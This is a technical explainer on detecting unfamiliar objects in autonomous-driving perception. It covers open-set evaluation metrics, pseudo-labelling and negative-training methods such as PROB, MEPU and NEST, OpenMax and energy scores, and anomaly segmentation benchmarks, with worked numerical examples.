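*Open-Set Object Detection Using Classification-free Object Proposal and Instance-level Contrastive Learning* (2022) calculates wilderness impact, as is usual, at the score threshold where the detector finds 80% of the known objects. Suppose the detector finds 800 of 1,000 known objects and makes 100 mistakes besides the 90 misnamed animals. Without the animals, its precision is 800/900, or 88.9%. Including them lowers it to 800/990, or 80.8%. The wilderness impact is 0.10, which equals the 90 errors divided by the 900 other detections. A test with three times as many cars would therefore cut the result to 0.03, although the detector treats animals the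 same as before.

The false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) comes from image classification. Testers set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of the known objects it has boxed, then measure what share of the boxed unknown objects it also accepts as known. If the example uses that threshold, FPR95 is 90 out of 150, or 60%. This calculation leaves out the 50 animals the detector missed.

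Miller and colleagues inverted this measure in 2021, which made it more useful for safety. They fixed the share of wrongly accepted unknown objects at 5% and measured how many correct detections remained. An ordinary Faster R-CNN kept only 47.2% of its correct detections on their version of VOC. A developer who demanded higher confidence to remove nearly all these errors would therefore also lose more than half of the correctly identified objects.

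The weaknesses become clearer if we run a second detector on the same test. It also labels 60 animals "unknown", but misnames only 10 and misses 130.

| | First detector | Second detector |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown recall | 30% | 30% |
| Absolute open-set error | 90 | 10 |
| Wilderness impact | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| FPR95 | 60% | 14% |
| Animals missed completely | 25% | 65% |

The second detector is probably worse for a car because it gives the planner no box for 130 of the 200 animals, even though it equals or beats the first on all four published measures.

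Average precision for unknowns does account for false alarms. Testers sort all the "unknown" boxes by score and work down the list, recording precision and recall at each step. Average precision is the area under the precision-recall curve, so a detector does well if its most confident alarms are real objects. If the first detector also drew 240 "unknown" boxes around nothing, its precision at the end of the list would be 60/300, or 20%. *Beyond Proposals* (2026) reports this measure beside average precision for known classes, and combines the two in a harmonic mean, which stays low if either is low. Scores of 40% and 10%, for instance, give 16%.

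But some of those 240 boxes may contain real objects that nobody labelled in the test images. For *Beyond Known Objects*, Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026) relabelled about 900 test images by hand, which raised the number of labelled unknown objects from 433 to 1,853. PROB's unknown recall then fell from 46.9% to 37.6% and its absolute open-set error rose from 770 to 1,855, although the detector was unchanged. Open-world papers prefer recall mainly because labels are missing, but recall evidently depends on the labels too.

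All these measures should be calculated separately for each kind of unknown. Suppose 100 of the 200 animals were deer, which appeared unlabelled in training, and 100 were kangaroos, which did not appear in training at all.

| | Labelled "unknown" | Given a known name | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 15 | 45 | 40 |
| Kangaroos | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| Total | 60 | 90 | 50 |

The overall recall of 30% doesn't represent either animal well. Based on the separate rows, the detector seems to have learned to treat deer as background, which a developer could start to correct by labelling the deer already in the images. For kangaroos, the larger problem is that the detector misclassifies so many of them as known objects.

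### A road test in which the ranking changes

Ammar and colleagues built OpenImagesRoad to test unseen objects on roads. From Open Images, a large public collection, they selected pictures with at least one vehicle or street sign and no indoor objects, which left 228,153 images and about 1.1 million labelled objects. Within each broad category, such as vehicles, they treated the more common half of the classes as known, provided each class had at least 60 examples. This gave 50 known classes and 113 unknown ones. They put every image with an unknown object into the test or validation set, so the training set contained no unknown objects.

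Making the rare classes unknown is sensible because a company is most likely to lack examples of rare objects. However, the pictures are ordinary photographs, and few show the road as a moving car's cameras would. The guarantee that unknown objects are absent from training also depends on the labels, which Ammar and colleagues took from a cleaned-up version of the collection.

They added two measures of their own. One is average precision with all labels ignored, which measures how well a detector locates objects. The other counts a detected unknown object as correct if the detector labels it either "unknown" or as a known class from the right broad category, such as "airplane" for a helicopter. The table compares two detectors on images that contain only unknown objects. OpenDet looks for objects that fall in the gaps between known classes, and OW-DETR++ trains on boxes that software has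 drawn around likely objects.

| | OpenDet | OW-DETR++ |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision for unknowns | 45.4% | 9.0% |
| Average precision, labels ignored | 32.5% | 56.4% |
| Average precision, broad category accepted | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Unknown recall | 82.3% | 84.7% |

OpenDet is far better at labelling unfamiliar objects "unknown", while OW-DETR++ is better at locating them and at choosing a related class. Unknown recall alone would have made the two look almost equal. OpenDet scores surprisingly low when labels are ignored, which Ammar and colleagues attribute to its tendency to draw two boxes on the same object, one labelled "unknown" and one with a known name. A planner would have to determine that both boxes refer to one animal.

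For a car that slows down for any solid object in its path, locating the object accurately matters more than labelling it correctly, so OW-DETR++ is the better choice. OpenDet would better suit a company that wants to collect unfamiliar objects for people to label. But OpenDet's advantage shrinks on the more realistic full test, where known objects appear as well. Its average precision for unknowns drops to 9.3%, against 3.1% for OW-DETR++, probably because the known objects give both detectors many more chances to raise a false alarm.

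The ranking also seems to depend on the kind of unknown. On a test that combines VOC and COCO, where many of the unknown objects appear unlabelled in training, OW-DETR++ had an unknown recall of 36.0% and OpenDet only 14.5%. On OpenImagesRoad the gap was much narrower, 74.5% against 71.5%. Ammar and colleagues conclude that methods which train on unlabelled objects do relatively better when those objects include the unknown ones. That is plausible, but the two tests also differ in their images, labels and number of known classes, so the swap experiment with deer and kangaroos would test this better.

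## Training a detector on the unlabelled objects in its images

Ordinary training treats unlabelled objects in the training images as background, so the detector learns to ignore them. Since 2021, researchers have found ways to use these objects as examples of something unfamiliar. These methods mainly help with known unknowns, because an unknown unknown such as a kangaroo does not appear in the images.

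### How ordinary training teaches a detector to ignore a dog

Suppose a training image shows two labelled cars and an unlabelled dog, and the known classes are car, pedestrian and cyclist. The dog's region matches no labelled box, so its target is "background". For each region, the training procedure calculates a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the detector assigned to the target. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p falls. The probabilities below are invented.

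| Region | Target | Probability of the target | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First car | Car | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Second car | Car | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| Dog | Background | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| Empty road | Background | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The detector correctly picked up signs of an object where the dog is, but the procedure treats this as the worst mistake in the image, and it accounts for 78% of the total loss.

Training changes the network to reduce the loss. The slope of the loss with respect to a class's raw score is p − 1 for the target and p for every other class, where p is the predicted probability of that class. For the dog, the slope is −0.7 for "background" and positive for the three known classes, so each training step raises the background score and lowers the others. After many such images, the detector might classify the dog as background with a probability of 0.95, which would reduce the loss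 to 0.05 and make the detector ignore dogs.

The first stage of a detector such as Faster R-CNN has the same problem. It gives each region an objectness score, and ordinary training pushes this score towards zero wherever there is no label, as Fang, Pang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Unsupervised Recognition of Unknown Objects for Open-World Object Detection*.

In practice, the detector does not fully learn to ignore unlabelled objects. In *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection*, Fontanel, Tarantino and colleagues (2022) trained a detector's first stage on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. The average probability it gave proposals of being an object was 0.98 for known objects and 0.97 for unknown ones. These averages cover only proposals that match a real object, so they leave out objects the first stage never proposed. Even so, the network had learned something about objects in general,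 and most remedies build on that.

### Labelling the likeliest regions automatically

The earliest remedy was to let software label the dog. ORE, the detector that Joseph and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this during training:

1. Collect the regions that the first stage proposes.
2. Set aside those that overlap a labelled object.
3. Sort the rest by objectness.
4. Give the top few the pseudo-label "unknown" and train on them as an extra class.

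If the dog's region ranks high enough, its target changes from "background" to "unknown", so training rewards the detector for finding it. ORE also trains the detector to produce similar internal features for objects in the same class and different features for objects in different classes, with "unknown" as one of the classes.

OW-DETR, from 2022, instead ranks the predicted boxes that match no labelled object by how strongly, on average, the underlying image network responds inside each one. The top five are labelled "unknown". This fixed quota suits some images badly. If the only unlabelled object is a dog on an empty road, at least four of the five pseudo-labels are wrong. In a street market with twelve unlabelled objects, at least seven remain background. In *CAT*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) object that a fixed selection rule cannot guarantee that training moves the model in the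 right direction. Ammar and colleagues let the number vary in OW-DETR++. They group similar parts of the image and keep the groups that receive more than the image's average attention from DINOv2.

Fontanel and colleagues' method, UNKAD, sets a threshold instead of a quota:

threshold = μ + λσ

μ is the mean objectness score of regions that fit labelled objects closely, σ is the standard deviation of those scores, and λ is 1. If the mean is 4 and the standard deviation 1.5, a region needs a score above 5.5. It must also have an IoU of no more than 0.3 with any labelled box. UNKAD trains the first stage, assigns pseudo-labels, trains the classifier with an added "unknown" class, and then repeats the process once with the first stage learning from the pseudo-labels too.

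The threshold is so strict that, if the scores follow a bell curve, only about 16% of the labelled objects would pass it themselves. That may partly explain why UNKAD found just 5.19% of unknown objects in its test. Only 2.83% of its "unknown" boxes were correct, or about one in 35. Fontanel and colleagues acknowledge that the method is far from ready for real use. Their motivating example is a car that has learned only city classes and meets a wild animal on a country road. But UNKAD can't pseudo-label such an animal if none appears in the city images.

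### Learning objectness from the known objects

Zohar, Wang and Yeung (2022), in *PROB*, avoid pseudo-labels by separating two questions that the earlier detectors answered together. One part of their network estimates whether a box holds an object, and another estimates its class if it does. The final score is the product:

p(class) = p(class, given an object) × p(object)

To estimate p(object), PROB represents each predicted box as a list of 256 numbers, its features. It calculates the mean and spread of these features over all its predictions and fits a single Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. The objectness score is

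p(object) = exp(−d²)

where d is the distance from the mean, adjusted for the spread in each direction. A box at a distance of 0.5 scores 0.78, and a box at a distance of 2 scores 0.02. If the classifier gives both boxes a 60% chance of being "unknown", their final scores are 0.47 and 0.01.

Training alternates between updating the Gaussian and moving the features of labelled objects closer to its centre. The objectness loss has no term for unmatched boxes, so it doesn't push the dog's features away. If the dog's features are similar enough to those of labelled objects, they will end up near the centre too.

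This raised unknown recall on Task 1 of the mixed split from OW-DETR's 7.5% to 19.4%, with almost the same accuracy on known classes. Zohar and colleagues also cite a detector of the same basic type that was trained with real labels for the unknown classes. Its unknown recall was only 31.6%, so missing labels were not the only cause of low recall. Its average precision on the known classes was 62.5%, against 60.3% for an ordinary version trained without those labels. Treating unlabelled objects as background may therefore slightly harm the detection of known objects too.

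### Pseudo-labels that rely less on the known classes

ORE, OW-DETR and PROB all learn what an object looks like from the labelled classes. A detector trained on cars may therefore find an unlabelled van but miss a mattress. Fang and colleagues call this label bias, and their method, MEPU, is designed to reduce it by looking for unusual regions.

MEPU starts with boxes from a program that needs no human labels, such as Selective Search, which merges neighbouring patches of similar colour and texture. Many of these boxes contain only background. To separate them from boxes that contain objects, MEPU trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses image features and then tries to reconstruct them. Sky, grass and plain walls appear in many images and have simple patterns, so the autoencoder reconstructs them well. Objects vary more, so their reconstructions have larger errors.

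The labelled objects still have a role, because MEPU uses them to estimate which errors are typical of objects. It then gives each candidate box a weight:

weight = (f_object / (f_object + f_background))^4

The two f values measure how common the box's reconstruction error is among labelled objects and among background regions. If the error is nine times as common among objects as among background regions, the weight is 0.9^4, or 0.66. If it is equally common in both, the weight is 0.06, so a box that could as easily be background as an object has little influence on training.

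To find objects that have no candidate box, MEPU adds a part that predicts how well a box fits an object. MEPU trains this part only on boxes that overlap a labelled or pseudo-labelled object, so an unlabelled dog elsewhere in the image does not count as a negative example. The best-scoring 30% of the new boxes become pseudo-labels for another round of training, which is why Fang and colleagues call the process self-training.

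On a road, rarity does not reliably indicate an object. A patterned crossing could produce a large error, while a plain grey mattress could produce a small one. MEPU also discards candidate boxes of 2,000 pixels or less, to remove poor ones. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, the box around a dog 1 metre long and 0.6 metres high would be too small to keep beyond about 17 metres. A car at 90 km/h needs about 57 metres to stop, so a driving company would have to change this rule.

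### Current results

Later detectors have improved considerably on these results. *OW-DAR* (Ye, Xi and Luo, 2026) keeps MEPU's reconstruction errors but hides 60% of the feature map before the autoencoder reconstructs it. The autoencoder can still fill in plain background from what remains, but has more difficulty with objects. OW-DAR also averages the error over each candidate box, so that one odd patch of wall is less likely to count as an object. Its unknown recall drops only slightly, from 52.1% to 51.8%, when the candidate boxes are random. It processes 35 images a second on one graphics card.

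The table gives Task 1 results. The last row is NEST, the detector that Zhang and colleagues built.

| Detector | Unknown recall, mixed split | Average precision on known classes, mixed split | Unknown recall, grouped split |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORE | 4.9% | 56.0% | 1.5% |
| OW-DETR | 7.5% | 59.2% | 5.7% |
| PROB | 19.4% | 59.5% | 17.6% |
| MEPU | 31.6% | 60.2% | 37.9% |
| OW-DAR | not reported | not reported | 52.1% |
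| NEST | 43.5% | 62.4% | 30.8% |

NEST has the highest recall on the mixed split, but OW-DAR is well ahead on the grouped one. Differences in the number of boxes could explain part of the gap. NEST keeps 100 boxes per image, shared between known and unknown objects. Fang and colleagues found that MEPU's recall on the grouped split rose from 25.1% to 54.8% when they counted its hundred best "unknown" boxes per image instead of its ten best.

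### Objects that a detector finds and then discards

A low recall suggests that a detector cannot see unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues tested this by following all 15,704 unknown objects in the Task 1 test of the mixed split through their detector. Each object could end up in one of five places:

1. No box covers it with an IoU of at least 0.5.
2. Boxes cover it, but all of them carry the name of a known class.
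3. The software deletes its "unknown" boxes when it removes duplicates.
4. Its "unknown" boxes do not make the final 100 for the image.
5. One of the final 100 boxes covers it and has the label "unknown", so the detector has found it.

They started with a detector that could label objects only as one of the 20 known classes. It drew boxes around 67.3% of the unknown objects and gave every one of them the name of a known class. For example, it labelled 66% of the trucks "car".

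Next they added an output called "not known", which covers both unfamiliar objects and background. The share of objects with only known names fell from 67.3% to 0.4%, but the detector still found almost no unknown objects, because they now dropped out at the fourth step.

| Version of the detector | Found | Outside the final 100 | Lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known classes only | 0% | 0% | 100% |
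| With "not known" output | 0.52% | 61.1% | 38.4% |
| With "not known" output and ranker | 43.5% | 18.7% | 37.8% |

The detector ranked boxes by the confidence scores of their labels. The median score for the label "not known" was higher for background (0.84) than for unknown objects (0.69), so patches of background displaced unknown objects from the final 100 boxes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unknown objects scored lower because they often resemble known ones, as a zebra resembles a horse. Reversing the ranking helps, but it favours unknown objects that look like known ones.

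Their better solution was a small added network, the ranker, which predicts how well each box fits an object. Its loss is

L = (1/|P|) × Σ |s − IoU|

where s is the predicted fit, IoU is the box's best overlap with any labelled object, and P is the set of boxes whose IoU is above 0.3. The sum covers only the boxes in P, and |P| is their number.

In the image with two cars and a dog, suppose one box fits a car with an IoU of 0.9, for which the ranker predicts 0.7. Another box covers the front half of the second car with an IoU of 0.5, for which the ranker predicts 0.6. The errors are 0.2 and 0.1, so the loss is 0.15. The box on the dog has an IoU of 0 and is not in P, so the ranker is not trained to score it low. The ranker learns from the cars what a well-placed box looks like and can apply this to the dog.

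The design also stops labelling a dog as "background", the error that caused the original problem. It uses the label "not known", which is true of both the dog and the asphalt around it. The classifier can learn this label safely, provided that the ranker then separates the dog from the asphalt.

The cut-off of 0.3 matters because with a cut-off of 0, boxes on unlabelled objects enter the loss with a target near zero, and the ranker learns to reject them. In Zhang and colleagues' tuning experiment, this lowered recall from more than 70% to 60%. If the cut-off is too high, the ranker is never trained on low targets, so it scores background almost as high as unknown objects.

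Between 95% and 99% of the boxes in training have the target "not known", which makes the detector predict "not known" too readily. To compensate, Zhang and colleagues also subtract a constant from the raw score for "not known". Without this step, average precision on the known classes was about 7.5 points lower in the tuning experiment.

NEST still misses more than half of the unknown objects in the test. Better ranking could recover at most the 18.7% outside the final 100, and finding most of the rest would require better boxes or labels. The ranker learned to judge fit only from labelled objects, so it may judge fit less well for a heap of crash debris than for a dog. The mixed split uses everyday photographs and tests mostly known unknowns, so the 43.5% is a poor guide to how often NEST would find a kangaroo from a moving car. A separate part of NEST assigns unknown objects to broad categories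 such as "animal".

### Using labelled negatives

A company can pay people to mark the dog as belonging to none of the known classes instead of relying on pseudo-labels. The dog then becomes a labelled negative. This costs less than having people name every object, since nobody has to decide what each one is.

The obvious way to use negatives is to train one extra class on them. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, argue that this forces very different things into one region of the feature space. They keep only the known classes and train the network to spread its probability evenly when it sees a negative. With C known classes, the loss for a negative is

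loss = −(1/C) × Σ ln p(class)

If the network scores a dog 0.90 for "car" and 0.05 for each of the other two classes, the loss is 2.03. The loss is lowest, at 1.10, when all three scores are one third. A threshold of, say, 0.8 would then reject the dog. A second version, the objectosphere loss, also shrinks the features of negatives towards zero and keeps those of known objects above a minimum length.

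They tested both on handwriting, with digits as known classes and Latin letters as negatives. The unknown test characters came from Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, which was not in the training data. They set the threshold so that the network accepted only one in 1,000 of these characters as a digit, then counted how many real digits it still recognised.

| Training method | Digits still recognised |
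|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, no negatives | 0% |
| Extra background class | 44% |
| Even probabilities for negatives | 87% |
| Objectosphere | 91% |

The benefit was smaller for photographs. At a looser threshold, which accepted one unknown photograph in 100, the network recognised 23% of known objects when trained without negatives and 43% when trained with the best version of the new loss.

The choice of negatives also mattered. Training on letters protected the digit classifier against photographs, but training on photographs did not protect it against letters. Negatives are evidently more effective when they resemble the known classes. Deer and cattle would probably be more useful negatives than sofas for a driving system whose known classes include dogs.

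*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) applies the idea with a large collection of outside data:

total loss = loss on known examples + λ × loss on outliers

The constant λ sets how much the outliers count. Salehi and colleagues explain that, for classifiers, the second term again rewards spreading probability evenly across the classes. The training outliers were separate from the test outliers, and what the networks learned from the first set carried over to the second.

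*LORD* examined this transfer more closely with six kinds of classifier, on photographs of objects and faces. It compared using negatives as one class, as a separate class for each example, or only as counterexamples when learning each known class. The last worked best in most tests. It scored the classifiers twice, once with the negative classes included in the test and once with only never-seen classes as unknowns.

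Training on negatives improved results by up to 30% when the test included the same negative classes. The gains were usually smaller on classes never seen in training. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each image with the most similar training examples, even did worse with negatives than without them on one dataset. A company that trains on dogs as negatives and then tests on dogs will therefore overestimate how well its system rejects kangaroos.

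*LORD* also made artificial negatives by averaging the features of examples from two known classes. For some classifiers, these worked about as well as real negatives. But an average can fall within a third known class, and the classifier then learns to reject real members of that class. *LORD* reduced this risk by discarding averages that were too close to the centre of any known class.

All these experiments used whole images or cropped faces. In a road scene, the detector must put a box around the animal before classifying it. If this first stage misses the animal, training the classifier on labelled negatives cannot help.

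### How the training goes wrong

Wrong pseudo-labels are the most direct problem. If the software labels a shadow "unknown", the detector may learn to report shadows, and in self-training those reports can become the next round's labels. Ye and colleagues show an example of the result, in which SGROD, a detector that learns from the outlining model SAM, marked large areas of wall and floor as unknown objects.

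Pseudo-labels can also mark parts of known objects as unknown objects. A wheel that fills 5% of a car's box has an IoU of only 0.05 with that box, so UNKAD's overlap rule would allow the wheel to become a separate unknown object. Developers can detect both errors by checking how many of a few hundred randomly chosen pseudo-labels contain a whole, unlabelled object. They should also measure recall for each hidden class. If a detector finds most trucks but almost no mattresses, its pseudo-labels probably favour objects that resemble the known classes.

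A detector may also put "unknown" boxes everywhere, which makes its recall look good. In one experiment, Zohar and colleagues switched off the step that moves labelled objects towards the centre of PROB's Gaussian, which made the objectness scores random. Unknown recall rose from 19.4% to 21.1%, although the detector was labelling many patches of background as unknown. The fault showed in the average precision on the known classes, which fell from 59.5% to 39.3%.

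A more direct check is to run the detector on images of empty road and count its "unknown" boxes. A rate of false boxes that seems low for photographs can be too high for video. At 35 images a second, one false box in every 1,000 images is about two a minute.

The third danger is that the detector gets worse at recognising cars and people. Ma and colleagues report that adding unknown objects to a standard detector can make it substantially worse at detecting known ones. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, combining PROB with SAM raised unknown recall on the grouped split from 17.6% to 46.8%, but average precision on known classes fell from 73.5% to 71.4%. The number of unknown objects misclassified as known ones also tripled, from 2,014 to 6,109. Their own detector lost a little accuracy on known classes too when they added SAM's boxes, which they blame on inaccurate pseudo-labelled boxes that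 compete with the real labels.

To find such a loss, developers can train the same detector with and without the unknown objects and compare its accuracy on each known class. NEST's average precision was 62.4%, against 63.3% for the version with only known classes. The difference is small, but it is an average over 20 classes, so the fall in one class could be much larger. If the other 19 stayed the same, a drop of 18 points for pedestrians alone would produce the same difference.

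## Detecting objects that were absent from training

Pseudo-labels and labelled negatives cannot prepare a detector for a kangaroo if the training images contain none. A system can still react to the animal by comparing its features with those of the known classes, or by comparing the whole scene with an ordinary road. Lidar and stereo cameras can also show that something fills the space ahead, whatever it looks like.

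### How far a known class extends

Methods that rely on the known classes need a rule for where each class ends. The usual starting point is open space risk, the share of the space assigned to a class that lies more than a distance r from every training example. Bendale and Boult adapted this measure from 2013 work by Walter Scheirer and colleagues.

Suppose a system recognises objects only by their length, up to 13 metres, and its training cars are all between 4 and 5 metres long. If r is 0.5 metres, everything from 3.5 to 5.5 metres counts as close to a known car. A classifier that has to choose between "pedestrian" and "car" might call everything over 3 metres a car, including a 9-metre fallen tree. That range spans 10 metres, 8 of which are open space, so the risk is 0.8. A classifier that accepts only lengths from 3.4 to 5.6 metres as cars has a risk of 0.2/2.2, or 0.09.

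A system could reduce the risk to zero by rejecting everything. Open-set recognition therefore minimises a sum,

open space risk + λ × error on known examples

where λ sets how much mistakes on known objects count. Geng and colleagues point out that the first term is hard to analyse, because unknown unknowns are absent from training. The result also depends on r, which the developer chooses. With r at 1 metre, the first classifier's risk would be 0.7.

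### OpenMax

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, called open-set recognition with deep networks an unsolved problem. Their solution, OpenMax, replaces softmax as the last step of a classifier:

1. For each class, average the raw scores of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from the average, and fit a statistical curve for extreme values to the largest distances.
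3. For a new image, use the curve to turn its distance from the average into a probability that it is an outlier.
4. Lower the scores of the top classes according to that probability, and give the amount removed to an extra class, "unknown".
5. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the one for "unknown".

Suppose the average for "car" is (8, 1, 0), the raw scores of the real car in the earlier softmax example. The deer's scores were (3, −4, −5), so their distance from that average is √(5² + 5² + 5²), or about 8.7. If almost no training car lies that far out, the curve might give an outlier probability of 0.9. OpenMax then lowers the deer's "car" score from 3 to 0.3 and adds the other 2.7 to "unknown". If the other scores stay the same, softmax gives 92% "unknown" and 8% "car". The real car's scores match the average, so its "car" score stays at 8 and softmax still gives 99.8% "car".

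The pattern of scores matters as well as their level. A photograph of a hammerhead shark raises the "hammerhead" score and also the scores for other sharks and for whales. Researchers can construct a meaningless image that produces a high "hammerhead" score, but the related scores usually don't rise with it, so the image's scores are far from the average for hammerheads.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images. Of these, 50,000 showed the 1,000 classes the network was trained to recognise, 15,000 showed other classes, and 15,000 were artificial images designed to fool networks. OpenMax classified 9,847 more images correctly than the unmodified network. But a simple threshold on softmax achieved much of that gain, and OpenMax beat it by only 3,450 images, or 4.3% of the test.

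They also proved that OpenMax limits open space risk, although the proof applies only to distances between raw scores. If a network gives a deer nearly the same scores as a horse, the deer counts as close to a known class. OpenMax was unlikely to reject unknown classes that were close variants of known ones. A car trained to recognise horses might therefore flag a mattress as unknown more reliably than a deer. In *Learning and the Unknown*, Boult later summarised the underlying problem as "uncertain is not unknown" and judged the techniques of the time insufficient for unknown inputs, especially in deep networks.

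### The energy score

The energy score needs no stored averages or fitted curves. It combines the raw scores z into one number:

E = −ln Σ e^z

A higher energy means that the network found less evidence for any known class. For the real car, the sum is e⁸ + e¹ + e⁰, or about 2,985, and the energy is −8.0. For the deer it is −3.0. The energies differ by the 5 points that softmax cancelled out. The connection between the two is

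ln(highest softmax value) = highest raw score + E

For the car, this is 8 − 8.0012, and for the deer it is 3 − 3.0012. Both equal −0.0012, which corresponds to a softmax value of 99.88%.

A threshold of −5 would accept the car and flag the deer. The table adds some invented cases in which the same threshold fails.

| Object | Raw scores | Highest softmax value | Energy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
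| Real car | 8, 1, 0 | 99.9% | −8.0 | Accepted |
| Deer | 3, −4, −5 | 99.9% | −3.0 | Flagged |
| Distant car in fog | 3, −4, −5 | 99.9% | −3.0 | Flagged by mistake |
| Trailer that looks much like a car | 8, 1, 0 | 99.9% | −8.0 | Accepted by mistake |
| Object with some features of every class | 7, 7, 7 | 33.3% | −8.1 | Accepted by mistake |

Energy fails when an unfamiliar object produces strong evidence for a known class, or when a known object produces weak evidence. In the last row, no class stands out, so softmax would have revealed the problem. Energy adds up the evidence for all the classes, so the object scores as even more familiar than the real car.

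Real networks can fail this way too. In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) calculated energy scores for lidar points with five networks. With three of them, a random unknown point had a higher energy than a random known point in only 38% to 47% of comparisons, whereas guessing would give 50%. The other two reached 71% and 75%. A developer therefore has to test the energy score on each new network.

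### Making room for unfamiliar objects

Training can widen the gap between known and unfamiliar objects. *Addressing Open-set Object Detection for Autonomous Driving perception* (Bunel, Guériau and colleagues, 2024) describes the two parts of OpenDet, one of the detectors in Ammar and colleagues' road test. Contrastive training pulls the features of objects in the same class together and pushes different classes apart, which enlarges the sparse regions between them. A second component then learns to identify unknown objects in those regions.

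If the features lie on a square 10 units wide, three classes that each fill a circle of radius 2 take up 38% of it. If training shrinks the radius to 1, they take up 9%, and an unfamiliar object is more likely to fall outside them. This helps only if the network does not also move the unfamiliar object into the smaller circles. A network that has learned to group everything horse-like together may put a deer in that group.

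Du, Wang and colleagues, in *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, use unlabelled things in driving video to train the energy score. Their example is a deer that an ordinary detector confidently labels "pedestrian". Nobody has to supply pictures of deer, because the video already contains billboards, street lights, bridges and trees that are neither cars nor pedestrians. The method, STUD, works like this:

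1. Take a labelled object, such as a car, from one frame, and sample three other frames from the same stretch of video.
2. Calculate the energy of each candidate region in those frames and keep the middle fifth, from the 40th to the 60th percentile. This is meant to leave out both known objects and plain background.
3. Measure how much the features of each remaining region differ from those of the car.
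4. Average the features of these regions, giving more weight to those that differ most. The result is an artificial unknown object.
5. Train the detector to give labelled objects low energy and artificial unknowns high energy.

The weights in step 4 come from a softmax over the squared distances. If three regions have squared distances of 1, 2 and 3 from the car, their weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The most different region contributes the most, but the others add variety.

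Du and colleagues trained a detector with STUD on BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, and tested it on objects from two other datasets, leaving out classes that also appeared in the training data. STUD cut FPR95, the share of unknown objects wrongly accepted as known, by 10.88% compared with the best earlier method, without making the detector worse at finding known objects.

STUD therefore uses known unknowns to prepare for unknown unknowns. Billboards and street lights are common in driving video, but unlike deer, they do not move or have legs, so a detector that learns to flag them as unfamiliar may not do the same for deer. The energy score also applies only to objects that the detector has already drawn a box around.

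### Using the road as a clue

An object's position can help even when its appearance doesn't. Bunel and colleagues give the example of a ball, which matters to a car if it is crossing the road but not if it is lying on a balcony. Their detector, ADOS, examines a strip around the bottom of each box and calculates

on-road score = drivable pixels in the strip / all pixels in the strip

If 540 of 600 pixels in the strip show drivable ground, the score is 0.9. ADOS reports an object as unknown if this score is above 0.4, a separate score for how well the box fits is above 0.5, and the classifier assigns the object to "background". The network learns the on-road score from images in which people have labelled the ground, so it needs no examples of unknown objects.

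"Drivable" here includes pavements and open terrain, so a deer on a grass verge can still qualify. A deer behind a parked car might not, because the strip would show the car instead of the ground.

### Marking unfamiliar pixels

Anomaly segmentation scores each pixel by how likely it is to belong to something outside the known classes. It doesn't need a bounding box, so it can mark a heap of debris with no clear outline. Most camera-based methods start from a network trained on the 19 standard classes of Cityscapes.

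Researchers compare these methods on a few small collections of images. Lost and Found contains photographs of 42 types of real objects on roads. The Fishyscapes benchmark uses 100 of these images for validation, plus 30 "Static" images made by pasting unrelated objects into Cityscapes scenes. SegmentMeIfYouCan has an Anomaly track with 10 validation and 100 test images, and an Obstacle track with 30 validation and 327 test images. The Obstacle track focuses on small hazards, some at night or in bad weather.

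In July 2026, Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, published a method that needs no further training. It starts with Mask2Former, a network that divides an image into up to 100 regions and gives each a class. The method first lowers the anomaly score wherever the network is confident of a known class:

rejection score = 1 − (confidence that the pixel is in the region × confidence in the region's class)

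The score is about 0.15 for a pixel of plain road, with confidences of 0.95 and 0.90, and 0.91 for a pixel on a mattress, which the network assigns to the road with a confidence of only 0.10. An earlier method, Maskomaly, found by trial that four of the network's outputs tend to respond to anomalies. Yan and Elger keep that signal and give it 40% of the weight.

The program's new step is to draw a filled outline around the area that the network recognises as road, then look for gaps inside it. Both a mattress and a car in the lane leave gaps, so CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, compares each gap with the names of the 19 known classes. If CLIP is more than 80% confident that a gap matches one of them, the program lowers the gap's anomaly score to 0.05. Otherwise it raises the score to 0.99.

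The table gives results on the validation images. The false alarm column shows the share of ordinary pixels that a method flags at the threshold where it detects 95% of the anomalous ones.

| Method | Lost and Found, average precision | Lost and Found, false alarms | Static, average precision | Anomaly track, average precision | Obstacle track, average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 6.0% | 45.6% | 14.2% | 40.4% | 43.4% |
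| PEBAL | 58.8% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 53.1% | 10.5% |
| RPL+CoroCL | 70.6% | 2.5% | 92.5% | 88.6% | 96.9% |
| Maskomaly | 17.2% | 35.7% | 53.1% | 94.1% | 88.5% |
| Yan and Elger | 75.0% | 11.2% | 65.4% | 92.9% | 93.2% |

PEBAL and RPL+CoroCL train on street scenes with objects from other images pasted in, which probably helps them on the Static images, where the unfamiliar objects are also pasted in. PEBAL's precision falls from 92.1% on pasted objects to 58.8% on real ones and 10.5% on small obstacles, so results on pasted objects alone are not enough to judge a method.

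Yan and Elger's method has the highest average precision on Lost and Found, but RPL+CoroCL would produce fewer false alarms at a threshold set to catch nearly all hazards. Its false alarm rate is 2.5%, compared with 11.2% for Yan and Elger's method. If every pixel counted in a 2,048 by 1,024 image, which has about 2.1 million, those rates would mean about 53,000 and 235,000 wrongly flagged pixels respectively. The false alarm rate may matter more than average precision because a car needs to catch nearly all hazards.

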